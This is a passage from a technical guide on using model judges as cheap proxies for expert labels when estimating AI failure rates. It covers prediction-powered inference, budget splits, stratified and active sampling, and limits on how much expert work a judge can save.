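For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show how to calculate ρ from the proxy's sensitivity (the share of flawed items it flags), its specificity (the share of sound items it passes), and the share of items that are flawed. Developers often publish the first two figures, but the third also makes a large difference. The proxy in the running example has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%. With 30% of outputs flawed, its correlation with the expert is 0.78. If only 5% were flawed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a correlation of 0.49, because most of the proxy's flags would be false alarms. A proxy that did well on a test set full of flaws may therefore save much less expert work on a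 system that rarely fails.

With a pilot sample, you don't have to rely on published figures. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, recommend spending a small part of the budget on labels of both kinds, estimating the variances from them, calculating the best split of the remaining money, and then collecting new data. They leave the pilot labels out of the final analysis, which keeps the data used to choose the split separate from the data analysed but can use up much of a small budget. In the running example, a pilot with 50 expert labels takes a quarter of the money, and discarding it raises the standard error from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

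Angelopoulos and colleagues send the first 200 items to the expert and use those labels to set p. They keep the pilot labels and, at the end, combine the pilot's average with the later estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. A pilot of 200 would use up the whole $20,000 here, so a smaller evaluation needs a smaller pilot. Because the optimum is so flat, a few dozen pairs will usually be enough to set the split. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried taking the parameters from a related dataset, such as earlier comparisons between other models.

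### Checking the split afterwards

Evaluators who have already collected some data can check their split using a rule from *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The paper divides an estimate's variance into calibration variance, which comes from having few expensive labels, and variance that comes from having a limited number of items. At the best split, the share of the variance due to calibration equals the share of the budget spent on expensive labels. If the variance share is larger, the evaluator should shift spending toward expensive labels, and if it is smaller, toward cheap ones.

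For the tuned estimate, the calibration part of the variance is Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n. With 180 expert labels and 2,000 proxy labels, this part makes up 88% of the total variance, while expert labels account for 90% of the spending. The variance share is smaller than the spending share, so the evaluator bought slightly too many expert labels.

The paper applies the check to one of its own experiments, in which the cheap model scored answers to 1,000 prompts and the trusted model, GPT-5, scored answers to 50 of those prompts. A cheap label cost 0.064 times as much as a GPT-5 label. Calibration caused about 90% of the variance, but the GPT-5 labels accounted for only 44% of the spending, so there were too few of them. It would have been best to send about 17% of the items to GPT-5 instead of 5%.

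By the paper's figures, the same money would have bought about 83 expensive labels and 490 cheap ones, which would have lowered the variance by 25%. That is a fairly modest gain from more than tripling the expert's share. According to the paper, the 5% was chosen to save money and was enough to rank the systems well.

If several systems can share one set of expensive labels, that set should be larger. The evaluator pays for cheap labels on every system's answers but for the expensive ones only once, so the best ratio grows with the square root of the number of systems. With five systems, it would rise from 17% to 38%. Sharing labels only works if the judge makes the same kind of errors on every system, which the evaluator has to test.

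### One label per item or several?

When comparing two systems, it is usually better to get one expert label per item and cover more items than to ask three experts about each item and take the majority verdict, even though experts sometimes disagree. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied an evaluator who has a fixed number of noisy labels to compare two binary classifiers (programs that answer yes-or-no questions) and picks the one that agrees with the labels more often. They proved that, for a large enough budget, the evaluator is most likely to pick the more accurate classifier with one label per item.

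A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Random labels would be right half the time, so the useful signal is the margin above chance, which grows from 30 to 39.6 points, a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items, one per item, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or about 1.73. Majority voting helps most when labels are barely better than chance, and even then three labels strengthen the signal by a factor of only 1.5.

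The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare outcome shrinks as a sample grows. The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and label quality at small budgets. One label per item was best in every case, and they conjecture that it always is.

The theorem assumes that a label is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes that labels are at least as reliable on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is. This second assumption could fail if the worse classifier had been trained on part of the test set and had learned its labelling errors. More labels per item can then reverse a wrong result. Dorner and Hardt leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, and whether buying a third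 label only when the first two disagree would help. They also assume that new items cost almost nothing, which is not true if each item is, for example, a long and expensive run of an AI agent.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also advises against repeated labels when ranking several models. It recommends judging all the models on the same items, so that differences in item difficulty don't distort the comparison.

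Dorner and Hardt list estimating a rate as an exception. If 30% of outputs are flawed and each label is right 80% of the time, single labels will mark about 38% of outputs as flawed, however many outputs the evaluator labels. Taking the majority of three labels per output reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since the estimate is still about 34%.

The exception disappears if the evaluator defines the target as the average verdict of a randomly chosen expert, because single labels are then unbiased. Double sampling strengthens the case for single labels. Every item in the large sample already has a proxy label, so an expert label on a new item costs no more than a second expert label on an old one, and it provides more information.

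Many raters per item are useful when the evaluator wants to study disagreement or the habits of individual raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looks for the number of raters per item that makes significance tests most reliable. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number for one measure was 40, and it rose to 100 when the test also modelled how each rater behaved across items. Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels per item on a small sample, to find out where people disagree and to improve the instructions, then buying one label per item once the instructions and the pool of raters are settled.

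## Which items should the expert see?

So far every item has had the same chance of going to the expert. That wastes expert labels when the proxy makes most of its mistakes on one kind of item. If a model judge grades arithmetic almost perfectly but often misgrades code, an expert who rechecks the arithmetic will mostly confirm verdicts that were already right.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example can sort the outputs into an easy half and a hard half. Proxy and expert disagree on 2% of the easy outputs and 18% of the hard ones. The overall disagreement rate is still 10%, and each half has four false alarms for every missed flaw, as in the whole set.

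### Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, a surveyor divides the population into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's result by its share of the population. In 1934 Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of measurements among the strata.

If stratum h contains a share W_h of the items, receives n_h expert labels, and has a standard deviation of S_h in the measured quantity, it adds about W_h²S_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimate. One more label there lowers the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label from the second to the first would lower the total variance. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore equal in every stratum, so n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h. Larger and more variable strata get more labels. If expert labels cost more in some strata,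 perhaps because the outputs there take longer to read, then by the same argument n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h divided by the square root of the price.

For the difference estimate, the expert labels measure the gap H − G, so S_h is the standard deviation of that gap. It is 0.14 in the easy half and 0.41 in the hard half. Neyman allocation assigns 46 of the 180 expert labels to the easy half and 134 to the hard half. With 2,000 proxy labels, the standard error falls from 2.4 points to 2.2.

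Stratified PPI (Fisch et al., 2024) applies the correction separately within each stratum. Each stratum can then have its own tuning weight and number of expert labels, so the judge's labels can be weighted according to how reliable they are in that stratum.

The evaluator has to estimate S_h, and an estimate from a small pilot can be too low. If the expert labels 25 easy outputs, there is a 60% chance that the proxy is right on all of them. The estimated S_h is then zero, and the formula would assign no further labels to that half. Giving every stratum a minimum number of labels avoids this.

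*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source Python library that offers stratified PPI and several other ways of selecting items. Its Neyman option needs no pilot because it uses the spread of the proxy's labels in place of the spread of the proxy's errors, but the two can be very different. If a judge flags half the outputs in a stratum and is right every time, its labels are widely spread but there are no errors to correct. If it instead passes every output in the stratum, its labels have no spread, so under the formula the expert would see none of those outputs and any flaws in them would go unnoticed.

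### A probability for each item

Strata are a coarse tool if the evaluator has some idea of how reliable the proxy is on each individual item. In active sampling, every item gets its own probability π of going to the expert. The estimate is the inverse-probability one introduced earlier, which averages this over all N items:

G + (δ/π)(H − G)

An item goes to the expert (δ = 1) with probability π. If it does, it adds a correction of (H − G)/π, and otherwise it adds none. The correction is therefore H − G on average, and the whole expression averages to H. An item with a 5% chance of selection has its correction multiplied by 20 because it represents 20 items like it. The estimate is unbiased for any probabilities above zero, provided the evaluator knows them and fixes each one before seeing that item's expert label.

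The choice of probabilities does change the variance. Write u for the proxy's expected squared error on an item, given everything the evaluator can see about it. For yes-or-no labels, u is the chance that proxy and expert disagree. Then:

Var(estimate) = (Var(H) + E[u × (1/π − 1)])/N

For a given number of proxy and expert labels, the choice of which items the expert sees affects only the average of u/π. A small increase in one item's π lowers its u/π at a rate of u/π², and the extra cost is the same for every item. At the optimum, u/π² must be equal for all items, so π is proportional to √u. This is Neyman allocation again, with each item as its own stratum. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) derives the same rule and points out related results in survey sampling and elsewhere.

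In the running example, √0.18 is three times √0.02, so a hard output should be three times as likely as an easy one to reach the expert. The table compares this with other ratios for the estimate without tuning, always with about 1,900 proxy labels and 181 expert labels:

| Chance of selection, easy to hard | Expert labels, easy | Expert labels, hard | Standard error (points) | Variance compared with equal chances |
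|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 90 | 91 | 2.47 | same |
| 1:2 | 60 | 121 | 2.27 | 16% lower |
| 1:3 | 45 | 136 | 2.24 | 18% lower |
| 1:5 | 30 | 151 | 2.28 | 14% lower |
| 1:9 | 18 | 163 | 2.47 | same |
| 1:20 | 9 | 172 | 3.00 | 47% higher |

Selecting items in proportion to their disagreement rates gains nothing over giving every item an equal chance. The hard outputs are nine times as likely to be wrong, so the selection ratio would be 1:9. But if π is proportional to u, then u/π is the same for every item, and its average is exactly what equal chances would give. More extreme ratios do harm, because the few easy outputs that the expert sees each stand for so many others that a single error among them moves the estimate a long way.

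But the evaluator doesn't need to know the error rates precisely, since any ratio between 1:2 and 1:5 gets most of the benefit.

The possible gain depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. The best probabilities multiply the average of u/π by (average of √u)²/(average of u), which is 0.8 in the running example. If the disagreement rates were 5% and 15%, the total variance would fall by only 6%. If the proxy's error rate were 1% on four fifths of the outputs and 46% on the rest, the variance would fall by about half, even though the overall disagreement rate is 10% in every case.

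### Probabilities of one

The square-root rule can give selection probabilities above 1, which are impossible. For example, an evaluator who can afford expert labels for 80% of a fixed pool would need to select 40% of the easy half and 120% of the hard half. The best choice is then to send the whole hard half to the expert and spend the rest of the budget on 60% of the easy half.

Angelopoulos and colleagues build this cap into their second policy, which chooses the probabilities and the number of proxy labels together:

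π = min(γ√u, 1)

If no item reaches the cap, γ = √(r/(Var(H) − E[u])). In the running example, this gives probabilities of 4.3% and 12.8%, or about 2,100 proxy labels and 179 expert labels. The standard error is 2.23 points, barely below the 2.24 in the 1:3 row of the table, so adjusting the overall split helps little once the ratio is right. If some items reach the cap, γ has no simple formula, but a computer can try a range of cut-offs and keep the best.

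The cap matters most for poor proxies. Suppose that proxy and expert disagreed on 2% of the easy half and 48% of the hard half, or 25% overall. The proxy's mean squared error would then exceed the variance of the expert's labels, and without tuning, the best random policy would send every item to the expert. Active sampling can still use the proxy where it is accurate. The best active policy sends all of the hard half and about 23% of the easy half to the expert, so $20,000 buys about 320 proxy labels and 197 expert labels. The standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.2 for experts alone. In simulations with yes-or-no labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues also found that a proxy too inaccurate to help under random selection could cut the error substantially if its mistakes were concentrated in identifiable items.

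### Why no item may have a probability of zero

Even if the proxy's doubtful verdicts are the ones worth checking, sending the expert only the most doubtful items, instead of drawing items at random, can bias the estimate. Here the expert would see 181 outputs from the hard half, where the proxy's rate is 10.8 points too high, compared with 1.2 points in the easy half. If the evaluator treats the 181 as a random sample and subtracts 10.8 points from the proxy's overall rate of 36%, the estimate is about 25% instead of 30%.

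Inverse-probability weights can't fix this design. Each chosen item was certain to be chosen, so its correction gets a weight of 1. Averaged over 1,900 items, the corrections lower the estimate by one percentage point, to 35%. The other 1,700 or so outputs had no chance of selection, so we can't tell from the data how wrong the proxy is on them. Lower-ranked items get expert labels only when the budget is large enough to reach them.

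Giving an output a tiny probability of selection is enough to remove the bias, but the estimate can then depend heavily on whether that output is selected. If an output has a 0.1% chance of selection and the expert finds a flaw the proxy missed, that one correction counts 1,000 times and raises the estimate by over 50 points. In nearly all samples the output doesn't appear, and both the estimate and its standard error are too low. When failures are rare and the proxy is confident but wrong, 95% confidence intervals can miss the true rate much more than 5% of the time. On a set of card transactions with very few frauds, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found that three active methods' 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of trials, compared with 92% for random selection.

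The usual protection is to mix the active probabilities with equal ones. Wu and colleagues average the two, so every item keeps at least half the chance it would have under random selection. In the running example, each item then has at least a 4.8% chance of being selected, and no single correction can move the estimate by more than about 1.1 points. Even if the evaluator's guesses about u are badly wrong, the part of the variance that comes from u/π can be at most twice what it would be under random selection. If the guesses are right, the mix lowers the total variance by 13%, compared with 18% for the pure square-root rule.

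### Estimating where the proxy is wrong

Nobody knows u in advance, so it has to be estimated. The cheapest way is to use the proxy's own confidence. If a judge gives a probability g that an output is flawed, and its probabilities are accurate, its expected squared error is g(1 − g), which is largest when g is one half. For graded scores, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's errors.

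For yes-or-no labels, they make the selection probability proportional to the score 2 × min(g, 1 − g). When the probabilities are accurate, this score is twice the chance that the judge's verdict is wrong. It is therefore proportional to u and, for yes-or-no verdicts, gives the 1:9 ratio that brought no improvement in the table. Averaging these selection probabilities with equal ones changes the ratio to 1:2.3 and lowers the variance by 17%, almost as much as the ideal rule. Wu and colleagues use this combination, following recommendations by Zrnic and Candès. It guards against bad scores and also helps when the score makes the selection probabilities too unequal.

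Ma and Candès address the same problem more generally. Their method, OPAL, learns a smooth curve that maps any uncertainty score to a selection probability, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. If the score exaggerates the differences between items, the learned curve can be flatter.

OPAL also takes account of what the evaluator wants to estimate. One of its tests uses an odds ratio to compare how common an enlarged heart is in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40. An error on one patient's X-ray affects the ratio more if that patient belongs to the smaller group. If one group had nine times as many patients as the other, but the condition was equally common in both and the model equally accurate, each patient in the smaller group should be nine times as likely to get an expert label, so both groups would get the same number of labels. In this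 test, OPAL's estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many randomly chosen expert labels. That gain comes from both the model's predictions and the way OPAL selects items, but OPAL also did better than selecting items in proportion to uncertainty and than combining predictions with random selection.

Tuning also changes which items are worth checking. Once the estimate multiplies the proxy's labels by λ, the value of checking an item depends on the part of the expert's label that the scaled proxy label doesn't explain. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) bases its selection rule on this remainder. The paper estimates a model's average loss, meaning the average penalty for its wrong predictions. An item's ideal selection probability is proportional to |loss − λ(proxy loss − average proxy loss)|. Where the evaluator hasn't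 seen the true label, the rule uses a surrogate model's estimate of it.

They tested this on four tabular datasets and two image collections, with 500 labels and 1,000 trials each. The new method's median squared error was lower than that of random selection and two earlier active methods in most comparisons. On one image collection, with λ fixed at 1, it only matched random selection. One of the earlier methods, which ignores the proxy and picks items with a high expected loss, did worse than random selection on both image collections, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses badly. The other replaces the correction with a model's predictions for every item. It was sometimes more accurate with very few labels, but its estimates are biased and have no guaranteed confidence intervals. Replacing either the new method's selection rule or its estimator made it worse, so the gain came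 from using the two together.

### Learning from the first labels

An evaluator with no reliable scores can use expert labels to learn where the proxy fails. In a multiwave design, the expert first labels a random sample. The evaluator uses the proxy's errors on that sample to estimate u for the remaining items, and the next wave concentrates on items where u is high. This can continue for several waves.

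Later selections depend on what the earlier labels revealed, so the weights have to change. An item that first reaches the expert in the second wave was passed over in the first, with probability 1 − π₁, and then selected in the second, with probability π₂. Its second-wave weight is therefore 1/((1 − π₁)π₂). This weight would be enormous if π₁ were close to 1, so Kluger and Bates keep every probability away from both 0 and 1 in their proofs. They then average the weights from the separate waves.

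Their simulations used between a quarter and a third of the labels for the random first wave. Labels from the adaptive designs were worth up to about 1.8 times as many randomly selected labels, and the designs' 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Using six waves instead of two helped modestly in some experiments, and using 26 gave no visible further benefit, so two or three waves are probably enough. Keeping the first wave's labels in the final estimate was usually more efficient than discarding them, as the pilot design of Sui and colleagues does.

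These experiments estimated percentiles and regression coefficients, for which some items matter far more than others. To find the 95th percentile of maize yields, it helps to measure fields whose yields are probably close to that level. A failure rate is an average, so every item counts equally, and only the proxy's errors make one item more informative than another. A gain of 1.8 is therefore optimistic for someone estimating a failure rate. The useful items are different again when people compare outputs to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs from those judgments.

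Evaluators can also update the probabilities after every label. Zrnic and Candès go through the items in order, decide whether to label each one, and never return to an item they skipped. Wu and colleagues instead choose each new item from all the items not yet labeled. Their method was more efficient than the one-pass method in the vast majority of settings across eight datasets. It also uses exactly the planned number of labels. This helps when the proxy errs mostly in one direction, because a random number of corrections makes the total correction vary, as it did for the judge who marked every essay one point too high. Compared with random selection, however, the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced efficiency.

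### How much did selection save?

Published savings often combine two things, the benefit of having a proxy and the benefit of choosing items well. Zrnic and Candès separate them by comparing active sampling both with expert labels alone and with random selection that uses the same predictions:

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with no predictions | Labels saved compared with random selection and predictions |
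|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income in Californian census data | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

For the Biden question, the predictions alone would have saved about 80% of the labels, and selection then saved a quarter of the rest. The census result is the exception. Errors in predicted incomes can vary far more in size than errors on a yes-or-no question. The target was also a regression coefficient, so people with unusual ages carried more weight.

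In the same paper, active sampling did worse than random selection with the same predictions when the survey model was trained on only ten answers and never updated, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and active sampling then needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than random selection.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on data closer to AI evaluation. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between language models, to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model, fine-tuned to predict the costly rater's verdicts on other pairs of models. The costly rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdict was the majority of ten evaluations, five for each order of the two answers. The experiment involved no human experts, so it shows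 only how cheaply one can reproduce Gemini's average verdict.

When the researchers took the policy's settings from comparisons between other models, the active policy reached a typical error of 0.05, or five percentage points, with about 40% of the budget needed when every item goes to the costly rater. Random selection at the best fixed rate did nearly as well, so most of the saving came from using the cheap rater. To make the choice of items matter more, the researchers also built a version of the data that kept only the quarter of comparisons where the small model was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. On this version, the active policy clearly beat random selection, although it needed about 50% of the budget for sending every item to the costly rater.

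Gains were smaller when the policy had to learn its settings from a start-up phase of 200 expensive labels. On Attributed QA, where human raters had judged whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document, active sampling beat random selection only slightly because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little between items. A policy that knew the cheap rater's true errors would have done much better on several of these datasets, so better uncertainty estimates could still make selection more useful. They could help less with a very accurate rater that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because its chance of error is low on almost every item.

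Merad and colleagues directly compared strata with confidence scores. They used R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had labeled safe or risky. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge each conversation and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The model labeled 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. The correlation between the model's verdicts and the experts' was 0.59.

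With 100 expert labels, three methods gave valid intervals as narrow as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The first selected items at random, the second used the judge's confidence, and the third used Neyman allocation across five domains such as finance and programming. The third, stratified method did slightly better than the others, but random selection was also within that range, so choosing the items was equivalent to having at most about 10% more labels. The stratified design averaged only 20 expert labels per domain, well below the 50 that Merad and colleagues recommend for intervals based on the normal distribution, though its intervals remained valid in the simulation. If the data are already sorted by domain, stratifying is easier than eliciting a judge's confidence, and it worked at least as well in this test.

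## How much expert work can a proxy save?

Suppose proxy labels were free and the evaluator could collect as many as they liked. The expert labels would still limit the precision of the estimate. In the variance formula for the tuned estimate, the term Var(H)ρ²/N shrinks to nothing as N grows, which leaves Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n. With the same n expert labels and no proxy, the variance would be Var(H)/n. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the efficiency factor, which is how many times more expert labels the evaluator would need for the same precision without the proxy. It can never exceed:

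1/(1 − ρ²)

In the running example, ρ² is about 0.61, so the factor is at most about 2.6. Unlimited proxy labels would make 180 expert labels as good as 463. The 2,000 proxy labels used earlier already make those 180 as good as 406, so buying more would add little.

| Correlation between proxy and expert | Highest possible efficiency factor | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
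| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 90% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that when both labels are yes-or-no and the items are drawn at random, no unbiased estimate based on the labels alone can have a lower variance than the tuned one. Proxy labels also cost money, so the financial saving is below the ceiling. With a correlation of 0.71 and a cost ratio of 0.01, the ceiling is a factor of 2, but a dollar split optimally between proxy and expert labels is worth only about $1.65 spent on expert labels alone.

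*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared model judges with medical experts and finds correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These imply ceilings from about 1.2 to 8.6, with a median of 1.9, although three of the studies used rank correlations, which don't fit the formula exactly.

The correlation also depends on whose labels you treat as the truth. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average rating was reliable, so their ratings weren't just noise. A judge like this could save a useful amount of expert work but almost no crowd work, so you can't use a correlation measured on one panel to estimate the savings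 on another.

When two systems are compared, the saving depends on how well the differences in their proxy scores correlate with the differences in their expert scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) correlates the gap between two translation systems' human scores on each sentence with the gap between their automatic scores. The square of that correlation is roughly the share of human labels saved, so its sign doesn't matter. A metric that reliably gives the worse translation a higher score is useless on its own, but the correction can use it by giving it a negative weight. In the paper's data, using separate sentences for each system raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, which supports the earlier advice to judge all systems on the same items.

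### Agreement and correlation

Developers more often report how frequently a judge agrees with experts, and that figure says little about savings. Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed, and a proxy ignores their content and flags 5% of them at random. Out of 400 typical outputs:

| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: flawed | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Proxy: sound | 19 | 361 | 380 |
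| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Proxy and expert agree on 362 of 400 outputs, or 90.5%, slightly more than in the running example. The proxy is also unbiased, because it flags 20 outputs and the expert finds 20 flawed. But the expert finds flaws in 5% of the flagged outputs and 5% of the others, so a flag doesn't help predict the expert's label. The correlation is therefore zero and the efficiency factor is 1. Agreement is high only because both labels are nearly always "sound". Dorner and colleagues prove that zero correlation is possible at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, even for an unbiased judge.

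They suggest reporting balanced agreement instead, the average of the proxy's sensitivity and specificity. In the table above, these are 5% and 95%, so balanced agreement is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. In the running example it is 91%. If B is the balanced agreement (at least one half) and b is the share of flawed outputs, then:

4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ 2B − 1

For the running example, this puts ρ² between 0.56 and 0.82. The actual value, 0.61, is near the lower end, and Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

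Correlation can also mislead if the evaluator measures it on the wrong mix of items. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) asked models to score how well pairs of database entries matched. Over about 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of two human annotators. Among the pairs that did match, the correlations for the three models were only 0.23 to 0.41, because the annotators had given all of those pairs high scores and there was little variation to predict.

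### Noise among the human raters

The savings were small when researchers first tried this on language systems. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) combined 10,000 crowd worker judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions with the automatic metrics of the time, most of which count the words that an output shares with a reference text. The metrics cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between metric and human judgment was 0.31. Over half of all distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on word overlap.

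Weak metrics were only part of the problem. Chaganty and colleagues wanted to estimate what the average rater would say, and individual raters differ from that average. Let γ be the variance of individual ratings around the average rating of an output, divided by the variance of those averages across outputs. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average rater, then:

efficiency factor = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

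Even a metric that matches the average rater perfectly can't raise this above (1 + γ)/γ, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance that the metric is right and has to check its scores against noisy human ratings. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so the cap was 2. For fluency, γ was 1.23, so the cap was 1.8.

Chaganty and colleagues' formula is the earlier ceiling, 1/(1 − ρ²), with ρ² replaced by ρ²/(1 + γ), the squared correlation between a single rating and the metric. An evaluator who measures ρ against single expert labels has therefore already accounted for the noise in those labels.

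Better instructions can raise the cap. When workers corrected summaries instead of rating them, with the number of edits as the score, γ fell to 0.36. In one comparison, the efficiency factor rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But evaluating each summary cost about 40 cents instead of 15, and the number of edits isn't quite the same as quality.

Chaganty and colleagues also estimated the factors if only one of the two problems were removed. With noiseless raters, the existing metrics would have given 1.42 to 1.69. With the actual raters and a perfect metric, the range would have been 2.38 to 7.25. The highest of these factors exceed the formula's caps, probably because the "perfect" metric was the average of the same two or three ratings it was meant to predict, so it included some of their noise.

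### Judges no better than the systems they judge

Language models are much better proxies than word counts, but evaluators most need help with new systems, which may be better than any available judge. For this case, Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels. They assume that the model and the judge are each right at least half the time, and that the judge is right no more often than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most 2/ε. To replace nine tenths of the expert labels, a judge would therefore have to make at most a fifth as many errors as the model.

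When a model is usually right, it is easy to predict whether its answers are correct without a judge. If it is right 95% of the time, marking every answer correct gives a 5% error rate, so a judge with a 5% error rate does no better.

A short argument turns this into the bound. Let b be the model's accuracy, so Var(H) = b(1 − b). Among answers that get a particular verdict from the judge, let q be the share that are truly right. The variance left within that group is q(1 − q). Since the larger of q and 1 − q is at least one half, this product is at least half the smaller one, and the smaller one is the error rate of the best possible guess for that group. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least half the error rate of the best guesser. The best guesser either follows the judge, with error rate ε(1 − b), or declares everything right,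 with error rate 1 − b. If ε is at most 1, following the judge is at least as good, so:

1 − ρ² ≥ ½ε(1 − b)/(b(1 − b)) = ε/(2b) ≥ ε/2

The efficiency factor is then at most 2b/ε, which is never more than 2/ε.

How close a judge gets to the cap depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, which gives a cap of 1.8. The judge reaches it only if all its errors are rejections of right answers. If its errors are split evenly between rejecting right answers and passing wrong ones, the factor is 1.25. If the judge grades by comparing the model's yes-or-no answers with its own, and the model is right wherever the judge is, as in the reversed ranking described earlier, the factor can't exceed 1.125.

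In the running example, the system fails on 30% of outputs and the proxy errs on 10%, so ε is one third and the cap is 6. The actual ceiling is 2.6, well below the cap.

Dorner and colleagues used real correlations to calculate the ceiling, which assumes unlimited free proxy labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B supplied their own answers in place of the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when flagship models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the factor with GPT-4 as judge was close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the factor was below 2 even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

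All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system it judges. It still applies to better judges if the systems improve as fast.

More recent measurements are mostly in the same range. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral and Qwen judges on three collections of human preferences between AI responses. Using the judges' scores to organize the human sample reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.07 to 1.62. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Its reported errors imply that the best correction was equivalent to having 1.2 to 1.6 times as many human labels, although the paper estimated regression coefficients, not averages. The correlation of 0.59 for Claude Sonnet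 4.6's verdicts on the R-Judge conversations limits the gain to a factor of 1.5.

### Ways past a factor of two

The theorem doesn't apply if judging is sufficiently easier than doing the task, as Dorner and colleagues acknowledge. Attribution is a plausible example, because checking whether a passage supports an answer should be easier than finding the passage and writing the answer. Liu and colleagues tested an automatic attribution checker on 19 question-answering systems, and it reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. An evaluator may also have enough old labels to train a specialized judge, or may be evaluating a small, cheap model that a flagship model can easily outperform.

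A judge can also save more expert work by giving graded scores, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't separate outputs that are almost certainly flawed from those that are only suspicious. In the running example, the proxy flags 36 of every 100 outputs, and 28 of them are flawed. Suppose it also reported its confidence, and the expert would find flaws in 17 of the 18 flagged outputs with the highest confidence and 11 of the other 18. Using each group's actual flaw rate as the score would raise ρ² from 0.61 to 0.66 and the ceiling from 2.6 to 2.9.

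In another test on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced the answers of the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, with the probabilities it gave to each option. This raised the efficiency factor for every model judged. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. They also prove that the cap of 2 still holds for graded scores if the judge's probabilities, once corrected to match the actual frequencies, are no more accurate on average than the model's answers.

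Wang and Li compared a model's probabilities with hard yes-or-no labels derived from them. With plain correction, the probabilities lowered the typical error by 3% to 21% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Much of that gain probably arose because plain correction doesn't tune how much weight the scores get. On the comments and protest reports, plain correction with hard labels did worse than human labels alone for all three models, so the hard labels had too much weight. When a fitted model decided how to use the scores, the advantage of probabilities shrank to between 0.6% and 4%. At the smaller budgets they examined, that advantage saved up to about 12% of the human labels. Probabilities are therefore still worth requesting, since a model can usually report them at almost no extra cost. Without any human correction, they beat the hard labels in only five of the nine cases.

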